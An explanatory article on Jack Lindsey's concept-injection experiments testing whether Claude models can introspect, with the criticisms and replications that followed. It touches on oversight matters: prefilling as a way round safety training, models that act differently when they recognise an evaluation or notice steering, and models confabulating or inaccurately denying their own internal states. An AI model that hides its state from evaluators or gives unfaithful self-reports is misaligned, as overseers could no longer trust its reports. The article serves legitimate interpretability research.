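# Criticisms of Jack Lindsey's introspection claims and his responses

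## What did Lindsey claim, and how did he test it?

In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which reports that some of the company's Claude models can sometimes notice and name a concept that a researcher has placed directly in their internal activity. A preprint with the same title, Lindsey (2026), followed in January. Introspection ordinarily means observing one's own thoughts and reasoning about them. Critics objected that the models succeed too rarely, that the test is too artificial, that simpler processes could produce the same answers, and that calling the result "introspection" overstates it.

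Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, which involves modeling recordings of brain activity rather than handling brains. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast interview with his father, he jokingly calls it "the fake neuroscience". At Anthropic he works on interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside AI models, and leads a small group that studies topics such as personality, emotion and self-knowledge.

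A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in human text, which is full of people describing what they think, want and remember. The model can therefore produce a convincing account of its own thoughts whether or not the account matches anything inside it. A plausible report with no basis in what happened is called a confabulation, and conversation alone cannot distinguish it from genuine introspection. To get around this problem, Lindsey created an internal state in the model himself and then asked the model about it.

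### Activations, concept vectors and injection

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which reads the numbers and adds something to them. After the last layer, the numbers determine which token is likely to come next. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. Researchers with access to the model can record and change them.

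Concepts appear as recognisable patterns in a model's activations. In the podcast, Lindsey recalls a demonstration in which Anthropic found the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it, which made the model keep bringing up the bridge.

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, among them desks, gondolas and vinegar, and took the average. Subtracting that average cancels whatever all such requests have in common and leaves what is particular to bread:

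*v*(bread) = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(*w*) over the 100 baseline words *w*

Here *a* stands for the recorded activations at one layer, and the difference *v* is the concept vector. Lindsey injects the concept by adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations at the same layer while the model processes text unrelated to bread. If the layer would have produced *h*, the model continues with *h* + *α* · *v*(bread), where *α* is the injection strength. The text stays the same. Lindsey calls this procedure concept injection. It applies activation steering, an existing technique for pushing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. The main new element is the question he asks the model during the injection.

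### Four conditions for introspective awareness

Lindsey says a model shows introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions: accuracy, grounding, internality and what he calls metacognitive representation.

The simplest criterion is accuracy. A model fails it by claiming knowledge it lacks or by wrongly describing how it calculated a sum.

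Grounding means that the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. For example, a model's statement that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, is true but not grounded, because the model learned to say it in training and did not inspect its own architecture.

Internality requires that a model's state influence its description of that state inside the model, not through the words it has already written. Lindsey gives the example of a model that researchers have steered into an obsession with some topic, and that recognises the obsession after a few sentences. This fails the requirement because anyone reading the transcript could recognise the obsession too.

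Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation requires the model to have an internal state that represents the state it is reporting, and to have it by the time it makes the report. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", needs a noun, and produces "love". The report is accurate, depends on the state, and has an internal cause, but the model did not register anything about its own state before it produced the last word. To meet Lindsey's condition, it would need to represent something like "a thought about love", as distinct from the impulse to say "love".

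Lindsey concedes that he does not show this directly, and calls that an important limitation. His evidence is indirect. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, a question that the injected concept cannot answer by itself. An active bread pattern makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the model says yes or no. If the model says no in ordinary runs and yes under injection, Lindsey argues, something in it must have registered the impulse and turned that into an answer. He allows that it may have registered very little, perhaps only that the thought was unusual in the context.

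The definition allows for degrees, so a model might meet it only for some of its states and in some contexts. It also excludes much of what other researchers have called introspection. For example, some earlier studies tested whether models can predict how they would behave in a hypothetical situation. Lindsey prefers to call that self-modeling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

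### The injected-thoughts experiment

In the prompt for the main experiment, Lindsey tells the model that he is an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts at the blank line before this question and continues to the end of the reply, so the model processes the explanation of the set-up before the injection begins.

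Lindsey acknowledges that he hand-picked his opening examples. In one, he subtracted the activations evoked by a control prompt from those evoked by a prompt in capital letters, then injected the difference into Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested. The reply described what appeared to be an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting.

For the systematic version, he used a random list of 50 words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy, denim and bread, and made a vector for each word by the subtraction above. He tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. On each model he tried roughly evenly spaced layers, from the bottom of the network to the top, and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for every combination.

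Another Claude model, Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought, and then named the right concept or a close relative of it. A reply that used the concept word before affirming the injection failed.

Opus 4.1 did best with injection about two-thirds of the way through its layers at strength 2, where about 20% of its replies were hits. Strength 4 worked about as well. Opus 4 performed similarly, and the other models did worse. Lindsey recorded no false positives from the released models in 100 control trials without injection. His critics dispute, among other things, how much a 20% hit rate can establish. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it scored some hits in every category he tried, including countries and famous people.

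When the model missed an injected concept, it often reported nothing, especially at low strengths. Sometimes it denied detecting anything even though the injection had plainly affected its wording. With "ocean" injected, one reply said there was no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the output. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and stronger injections often produced garbled text.

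Lindsey ran the same test on models at other stages of training. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not post-trained as assistants, claimed injected thoughts fairly often when there were none. None of them correctly detected injected thoughts more often than it falsely claimed them. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these also had high false-positive rates, though a few did well. He concluded that post-training strongly affects whether the ability appears.

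The experiment depends heavily on the rule that the model must report an injected thought before it names the concept. In one reply, with "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first denied any injected thought, then described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", broke off at the odd phrase, and correctly said that the injected thought was about amphitheaters. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the model had already written the word and could have inferred the injection by reading its own output. When a reply reports an injected thought before the concept has appeared, the model can't have inferred the injection that way, so whatever led to the report must have happened in the activations.

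Detecting an injection is also harder to explain than naming the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same effect in openly available models, points out that adding a "bread" direction late in a network should make the model say "bread". To say correctly whether anything was added, the model must assess whether its internal state fits the rest of the context. Lindsey likewise does not find it surprising that a model talks about the concept once it has noticed the injection. To check whether injection simply makes models more likely to say "yes", he injected the same vectors while they answered unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

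### Thoughts and text, prefills, and thinking on request

Since the concept vectors come from activations that a written word evoked, an injection might work by making the model hallucinate the word in its input. Lindsey tested this by giving a model an ordinary sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and injecting an unrelated concept like bread over its tokens. In one run he asked what word the model thought about as it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence. A grader compared the first answer with a list of ten words that included the injected concept, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

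All the models did well above chance at getting both right, with Opus 4 and 4.1 ahead. They could therefore report the injected concept without it overwriting the text. Lindsey is modest about this result, treating it as proof that the ability exists but making no claim about how general it is. Researchers already knew that the middle layers of these networks hold material more abstract than the input words, and the Opus models did substantially worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

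In the prefill experiment, Lindsey did not ask the model to introspect. Users can sometimes write the beginning of a language model's reply, which is called prefilling and is a common way to get round safety training. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled the answer with an irrelevant word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model normally said it had not meant to say the word.

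The model could have reached that verdict in two ways. It could have worked out from the text what it would have said, or it could have checked its activations from before the answer, which already contained a prediction of what was coming. To find out which it did, Lindsey injected the bread vector on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text was unchanged, so a model that relied on the text alone should still have apologised. Instead, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept made the model apologise less often. Lindsey also injected random other concepts to control for the effect of intervening at all. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word had no similar effect.

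The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injection at the layer that worked best in the two earlier experiments had no effect here. Lindsey takes this as a sign of several separate mechanisms, each with a narrow purpose.

In the remaining experiment he measured the model's activations without injecting anything. He told a model to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and compared this with telling it not to think about them. For each token of the copied sentence he computed the cosine similarity between the activations and the aquarium vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In every model the average similarity was higher under "think" than under "don't think", and in most models it stayed above the baseline even under "don't think". Promising a reward for thinking about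 aquariums had much the same effect as a direct instruction, but sentences that only mentioned the topic, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had a weaker effect or none.

In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded to the baseline by the last layer, so the "thought" did not affect the output, while in the older Claude 3 models it persisted to the end. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness as he defines it. Researchers at Anthropic, his employer, returned to the subject in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). They had Claude concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and found words such as "orange" in its internal activity. They also repeated the injected-thoughts test, with "lightning" among the concepts.

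### The conclusion and its limits

Lindsey concludes from these results that current language models have "some functional introspective awareness" of their internal states. The word "functional" limits the claim to what models can do. When the paper came out, he told the technology news site VentureBeat that he was struck by "this one step of meta". For example, the model apparently recognized that it was thinking about betrayal, when he would have expected it only to repeat the word. He had not expected this without explicit training.

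He hedges the claim heavily, calling the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and saying that it usually fails. He used only one or a few prompts per experiment and thinks other wordings could change the results, possibly by a lot. Injection puts a model in a situation that never occurs in training or ordinary use. The concept vectors are imperfect, since the pattern he labels "bread" may carry other meanings for the model. The Claude models also differ from one another in too many ways for him to say why some outperform others. He does not claim to know the mechanism, which he thinks could be shallow and narrowly specialised.

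Lindsey can verify only part of even a successful report. He can confirm that something was injected and what it was, but he cannot check a model's claims that the thought felt intrusive or caused an emotional response. He suspects that much of this is embellishment. He advised VentureBeat's readers that, at least for now, "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning".

Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Lindsey grants that one could arguably read his results as evidence of access consciousness in language models, but he says they provide no direct evidence about whether the models have subjective experience.

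## Does success in one trial in five, on an artificial task, show anything?

The best Claude models detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials, and journalists disagreed about which part of that result to emphasize. Orland (2025) quoted Lindsey's abstract in the headline of an Ars Technica article, *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*. A day later, Gülen (2025) wrote in Dataconomy, in *Anthropic study reveals AIs can’t reliably explain their own thoughts*, that even the best models "only recognized the manipulation 20% of the time".

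*Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, granted that an 80% failure rate sounds unimpressive but called it striking that any model could do the task at all. Lindsey told Transformer, "The interesting thing is that this emerged without training." Nobody had taught the models to detect injections, so he had no reason to expect any success. His paper mentions a trend toward greater introspective capacity in more capable models, but he told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line". His comment in the interview fits the data better, since only two of the nine models stood out, and one was an update of the other.

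Experts interviewed for IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* found the work intriguing but warned against drawing parallels with humans. They said that a model that detects an internal change may simply be recognising a pattern that helps it perform better. One commenter on an online forum asked how people would do on a comparable test. The answer is unknown because researchers cannot plant an abstract noun in a human brain and check what the person reports.

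### Could the hits be luck?

Lucky guesses probably don't explain success in one trial in five. A lucky hit requires the model to claim an injected thought for no reason and then name the right concept by chance, so lucky hits can't be more common than baseless claims. The released models made no baseless claims in 100 control trials. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be about 5% (0.97 to the power of 100), so the true rate is probably below about 3%.

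Take 3% anyway, and assume that every baseless claim names the right concept. In 50 trials that gives 1.5 hits on average. A rate of 20% means 10 hits, and the chance of getting 10 or more is

*P* = sum over *k* from 10 to 50 of C(50, *k*) · 0.03^*k* · 0.97^(50−*k*) ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million. Lindsey tried many combinations of layer and strength and reported the best, which gave luck more chances. Allowing for 100 combinations multiplies the figure by at most 100, to about 2 in 10,000. That is still far too small for luck to be a good explanation. The calculation doesn't rule out other causes. In particular, the control trials had no injection, so they can't show whether injection itself makes a model more inclined to claim one.

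A better statistical complaint is that 20% is the best result from a sweep over layers and strengths. With 50 trials, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. Someone who didn't already know the best layer and strength would see fewer hits. But the neighbouring strength worked about as well, and a real ability could easily work only in a narrow range of settings. The sweep is therefore a reason not to quote 20% as a general success rate, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the ability exists.

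A model that detects 20% of injected concepts gives much stronger evidence when it reports an injection than when it reports nothing. If a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, a report of an injection raises the probability that one occurred from 50% to about 87%, even with a false-positive rate of 3%. If the model reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 45%. Lindsey told Transformer that it is dangerous for one part of a model to be doing something harmful while another part doesn't know. Self-reports with a 20% detection rate would miss most such cases. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, said in a video review that good introspection could be very useful but could also make models better at being unsafe. Lindsey suspects that the benefits outweigh the risks.

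### Signals that don't reach the answer

A hit rate is based only on what a model writes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, using the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then stopped the injection and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them later, so traces of the concept could remain. The wording of the exchange was the same with or without the injection, so the model could not detect the injection from the text alone.

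The researchers measured how likely the model was to continue "The answer is" with "yes". With a prompt modelled on Lindsey's, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone reading sampled replies would have concluded that the model noticed nothing. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document, based on a post on X by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, explaining how a language model can draw on its earlier internal states. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

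They also used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer favours. Under injection, "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that Lindsey's 20% may substantially understate what Claude models register, but this is an extrapolation because they had no access to Claude's activations. They don't know what weakens the signal, but one of their guesses is that post-training teaches models to deny having unusual abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers some support for this guess, because it reports that suppressing another open model's tendency to refuse raised detection.

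The model also retained some information about which concept it had received. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and measured how much its preferences among the numbers revealed about the right one. Perfect identification would yield 3.17 bits. Near the end of the network, they found 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. With the document, the model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time and "bread" 0.2%, but it also favoured "programming" on many trials with other concepts.

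Other results from the same study give reason to doubt that a better score means better introspection. The researchers repeated the test on two larger open models. The table shows accuracy averaged over injected and clean trials, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Lindsey-style prompt | With the document added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

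Llama got worse because the document led it to claim an injection in 97% of clean trials. Judging by the figures, it said "yes" in only about 73% of injected trials, so an injection now made a "yes" less likely. The smaller Qwen model reached its best accuracy, 84%, when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added a page of meaningless Latin text. They acknowledge that a model could answer that question from the concept's direct effect, without recognising that anyone had intervened.

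Their control questions gave mixed results too. Injection hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim that models can report on a specific intervention, but not that models monitor their own thoughts. Their results show that a hit rate from one prompt can be badly wrong in either direction. It may be low even when the model detects the injection, or high only because the prompt encourages "yes".

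### The test is artificial

Even if the successes are real, they might reveal little about a model's ordinary states. Lindsey concedes that nothing like concept injection happens to a model in training or normal use. One forum commenter compared the experiment to tapping people on the shoulder and treating their awareness of the tap as proof that they could also sense their heartbeat. A model could have a mechanism that responds to disturbances but none that tracks its usual activity.

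Lindsey's question was about disturbances from the beginning. According to Transformer, it grew out of the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. A user asked the altered model for an apple pie recipe that didn't mention the bridge. After a few normal steps, the model wrote that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, and then "Whoops, let me start over". The model could have noticed that mistake by reading its own text. Lindsey wondered whether a model could also detect the odd internal state that caused such a mistake.

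Lindsey's main prompt helps the model a lot by explaining the set-up. When he left out the explanation and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed something. If the model made baseless claims 3% of the time, over 40% of 50-reply sets would contain two or more by chance. This result gives almost no support to the idea that Claude spontaneously notices changes in its own state. At most, the main experiment shows that Claude can sometimes detect a change when told what to look for.

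A model's ability to detect an injection can still matter in its own right. Some researchers propose using activation steering in safety tests to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises an evaluation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn that such methods shouldn't rely on the model failing to notice the steering.

The prefill experiment partly answers the criticism that the task is artificial. Users do write words into a model's responses, and Claude disowns such words even without an injection. But only the runs with an injection show that its judgment can depend on its earlier activations. It is still unknown how much those activations contribute when nobody has altered them.

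### What Claude can report of its ordinary processing

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al.), which addresses ordinary processing more directly by examining which of its internal states Claude can put into words. Lindsey supervised the project and is the last author, and he and Wes Gurnee conceived the method.

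They call the method the Jacobian lens. It starts from how much a small change in the activations at one layer alters the last layer, at the same token or any later one, and averages this over about a thousand passages of text:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer, same or later token) / ∂*h*(chosen layer, chosen token)

Combining *J* with the model's output step gives a direction for each token in its vocabulary. Adding activity along the "soccer" direction makes Claude more likely to say "soccer" at some point, though not necessarily as the next word. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the activity they can build from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations at a layer.

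In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude said "rugby". To test whether J-space has a special role in such reports, they made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then swapped concepts across 14 categories, using perturbations of equal size. Swapping with the pure lens directions put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the parts inside J-space and 5% for the parts outside it. The last figure fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering J-space at later steps.

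These swaps are interventions too, but the request is ordinary and the inserted pattern replaces one that Claude formed by itself. Most of a concept vector seems to be useless for reporting the concept. This evidence is somewhat circular, since the researchers chose the lens directions for their ability to make Claude say particular words. And as in Lindsey's "love" example, Claude can name a sport without representing the fact that it is thinking about soccer.

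The researchers also repeated the injected-thoughts test, but they wrote the start of Claude's reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought. The test therefore covers only identification, not detection. With no injection, Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already picked up while Claude was reading the question. So Claude could complete a false claim about an injection with a concept that was active inside it.

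Other experiments show that Claude can't access much of its own processing. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. Claude said French when asked to name the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. It was using different internal information for the two tasks. Anthropic says that without J-space, Claude still speaks fluently and finds facts in a text roughly as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning drops to near zero.

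In one experiment without any intervention, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied out a sentence, and the concept usually appeared in J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model the figures were 17% and 30%, and neither kind of word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively read this as a trace of metacognition. They haven't shown that the failure to suppress the thought causes these words to appear, and the instruction alone might cause them to.

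Claude doesn't always say what the lens detects. When the researchers prefilled its answer with an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in J-space, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

### What outside experts accepted and doubted

Anthropic invited three responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely through a shared "workspace". They call the findings a landmark and accept that J-space makes information available for flexible use. They are more careful about self-monitoring, of which they see only "preliminary signatures". They also point out that earlier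 work by the group behind the paper found that a model's account of how it adds numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. Their commentary followed several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, some of which led to new experiments.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, find strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects directions that influence later words, so they could all have wide effects and still work through unrelated mechanisms. The four remain very uncertain whether language models have subjective experience.

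Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain. He reports that he and two junior researchers replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, perhaps because of their own errors or the model's weaker abilities. In the verbal-report experiment, the one closest to Lindsey's original question, swapping concepts had a "weak but positive" effect.

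## Does injection merely push the model to say yes?

An injection makes a model talk about the concept while it is running, whether or not the model notices it, so most of the evidence for introspection in Lindsey's main experiment comes from the "yes" that the model says first. If an injection can produce a "yes" in a model that has noticed nothing, the model will often go on to name the right concept, and its reply will look just like a real detection.

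Critics have suggested several ways injection could push the model to say "yes". The simplest is a yes-bias, where the injected vector makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question. The model should then also lean towards "yes" on questions unrelated to its internal state, and lean even further towards "yes" on questions it already answers that way.

If injection instead acted as noise, the foreign vector would disturb the computation in later layers and make the model less sure of whatever it was about to answer. A firm answer should then drift towards its opposite, whether it was "yes" or "no".

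The model might also say yes because doing so lets it mention the injected concept. Injecting "bread" pushes the model to write about bread, which it can do naturally after claiming to detect a thought but not after a plain "no". If this explanation is right, the model should say yes less often when the prompt lets it bring up bread after saying no.

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named the general problem "causal bypassing" in November 2025. It occurs when an intervention changes a model's internal state and also causes an accurate report of that state, but by a route that doesn't pass through the state. Yes-bias, noise and the urge to mention the concept are all possible routes, and the idea gives no definite prediction until someone specifies one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett considered Lindsey's detection question the strongest existing test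 against bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. Derek Shiller then pointed out that an urge to mention the concept could supply the connection, and they added a caveat.

### Twenty questions with the answer no

Lindsey used 20 unrelated questions as a control to detect both a general bias towards agreement and a loss of confidence. Ten were factual, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and ten were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. He found no increase in "yes" answers. Very strong injections made the replies incoherent, but his usual strength of 2 did not.

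Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, objected that Lindsey didn't present the data from this control, and that counting answers is too blunt a way to look for a bias. A model can become much more inclined to say yes without ever saying it. Log-odds measure the inclination:

log-odds of "yes" = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability of "yes". Zero means the model is evenly split, and a negative number means it leans towards "no". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection adds 3 to the log-odds on every question, whatever the question is about:

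| Question | Log-odds before | "Yes" before | Log-odds after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hesitantly says no | −4 | 1.8% | −1 | 27% |
| Model firmly says no | −12 | 0.0006% | −9 | 0.01% |

Suppose injection biases the model toward "yes" by the same amount on every question. If the model is hesitant about whether it detects an injected thought, this bias would make it claim to detect one in more than a quarter of trials. If it is firm about an unrelated question, such as one about penguins, the same bias would make it answer wrongly only about once in 8,000 replies, and Lindsey's control would show no increase. The control therefore works only if the model is about as hesitant over the unrelated questions as over injected thoughts. "Are you a human?", which is on Lindsey's list, probably doesn't meet that condition.

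A real shift toward "yes" can be hard to see when "yes" remains improbable. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel found that an injection raised the probability of "yes" to the detection question from 0.150% to 0.522% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an increase of about 1.25 in log-odds.

Godet directly measured how strongly Mistral 22B, an open model, favoured "yes" over "no". He used a much shorter prompt than Lindsey's, injected a vector for capital letters, and asked the model about an injected thought. For comparison, he also asked whether it believed that 1+1=3. As the injection got stronger, the answers to both questions shifted towards "yes" in the same way, with the same pattern across layers. At a strength of about 6, the model said yes to the injected thought and no to the arithmetic, so it would have passed Lindsey's check. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly. Godet concluded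 that the injection was confusing these models, and added that his experiments had no bearing on larger ones.

A reader who repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, using Lindsey's prompt and his method of making vectors, got more mixed results. The answers to the two questions separated clearly when "sandwich" was injected, but moved more closely together with "water". The larger model produced more of the clear separations. One person's graphs are weak evidence, but they suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the effect, even in fairly small models.

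A bias toward "yes" could explain one result in Lindsey's own paper. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but few replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Because the model already said "yes" fairly often without injection, a shift of about 1.1 in log-odds was enough to produce a noticeable increase. Some of the extra "yes" answers could still be correct detections, since the question was about the model's own state.

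Another of his results is evidence against noise as a full explanation. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors of the same size, but they should have worked equally well if any disturbance were enough. A random vector had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8 to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. However, concept vectors may simply disturb the later layers more, because they lie along directions that the model uses.

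### An urge to mention tomatoes

In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Derek Shiller compares the experiment to asking people whether they feel pain, pinching them, and counting "ouch" as a yes. The pinch produces the word without any reflection on the pain. Lindsey recorded his vectors just before the model answered a request to talk about a given word, so a vector for "tomato" may encode both the concept of a tomato and an intention to talk about tomatoes.

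Shiller illustrates this with invented conversations. A model with "tomato" injected might name Warhol's soup cans when asked for its favourite painting, or tell a joke about a tomato when given the chance. If asked whether it has received an injected concept, it might say yes, it sees red tomatoes. Unless the question about injection prompts the model to mention the concept more than other questions do, it may only be giving the model another opportunity to bring the concept up.

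One reply is that the "yes" comes before the concept word, so an urge to say the word can't explain the "yes". Shiller answers that models plan ahead, as Lindsey found in earlier work, so an urge to say "tomato" could shape the words leading up to it. He also points to Lindsey's failed trials, where a strong injection of "poetry" led the model to write that it found itself drawn to poetry. That sentence prepares for the word, and the model didn't just produce strings of poetic words.

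In correspondence, Shiller suggested letting the model talk about any concept it liked if it had not detected an injection. Lindsey tried this with a prompt that ended, "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice." Opus 4.1 could now give its usual "no" and still talk about an injected concept such as bread. Its detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, compared with about 20% under the original prompt. Lindsey told Shiller that the change made little difference and included the result in the paper, where he thanks Shiller for inspiring a control added in revision.

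If the urge to mention the concept caused most of the hits, the rate should have dropped sharply. A result of 9 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%, so the urge could still explain some of the hits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a stricter version of the test on open models, with a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, without false positives.

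Lindsey also tried subtracting a concept vector instead of adding it. At strength 4 this was about as effective as an ordinary injection, and the model named words with no apparent pattern, such as "Pennsylvania". A push toward talking about bread can't easily explain why subtracting the bread vector has a similar effect.

Shiller thinks both his explanation and Lindsey's could be wrong, because an injection can disrupt a model in many ways. For instance, post-training may have taught Claude to resist the suggestion that someone has tampered with it, since users could exploit such an admission. The lack of false positives would then reflect a firm habit of saying no, and an injection might merely disturb that habit.

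### Fourteen open models

Agastya Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, tested 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven injection depths and five strengths. For each model he compared the detection question with factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?":

score = Δ(detection question) − Δ(factual questions)

Δ is how much injection changes the model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured in log-odds. A clearly positive score would mean that injection affects the detection question in particular. The average score was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.16.

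Scores varied widely around that average. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and a small Llama model +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The score is also hard to interpret if the injection acts as noise. Suppose it halves every log-odds. A hesitant answer at −4 rises by 2, to −2, and a firm one at −12 rises by 6, to −6. If the hesitant answer is to the detection question, the score is 2 − 6 = −4, even though the injection halved both log-odds. Large scores in either direction may therefore depend partly on where the questions started. Sridharan found that the starting point largely predicted the shift, and that the most confident answers moved furthest.

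To separate noise from a yes-bias, he reversed the questions, asking whether the Earth is round and whether the current trial was a control trial without an injection. Several models moved towards "no" on the obvious facts, which noise would cause but a yes-bias would not. Other models gave odd results. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question, and Qwen-14B became more likely to say that an injected trial was a control. Mistral-123B moved in the right direction on the control-trial question, while its factual answers moved the other way. Across all the questions, though, strong preferences for either answer tended to shrink towards zero.

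He also injected one concept while asking about another, for example "masquerades" while asking whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that the "yes" didn't depend on which concept was present. It is weaker evidence about whether the models detected an injection at all, since a model could notice that something was there without knowing what.

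One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers replied that Sridharan had left the injection on while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched theirs off before asking the question, which reduces noise and means that continued injection can't explain why the model names the right concept. This is a fair defence of their experiment but not of Lindsey's, because he also left the injection on until the end of the answer. Sridharan didn't test any Claude model, and he says his results don't show that open models are incapable of introspection.

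### Asking where instead of whether

Godet looked for a test that didn't require a yes-or-no answer. In *Introspection via localization* (December 2025), he gave a model five numbered sentences and injected a concept into the activations of one of them. He also wrote the start of the reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number. Each concept was injected into all five sentences in turn, so a model that always chose the same number would score 20%, the same as guessing.

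In a sweep with 50 predictions per layer, Gemma 3 27B did best with injection at the 18th of its 62 layers, where it got 49 right (98%). Models with as few as about a billion parameters beat chance. Godet wrote that he had been sceptical but that the result had changed his mind quite a bit. He suggested that models in Lindsey's experiment might register injections but be unwilling to say so. Shiller thought the design avoided many of his worries, but he found the scores suspiciously good for such small models, given that Claude had done much worse on Lindsey's test.

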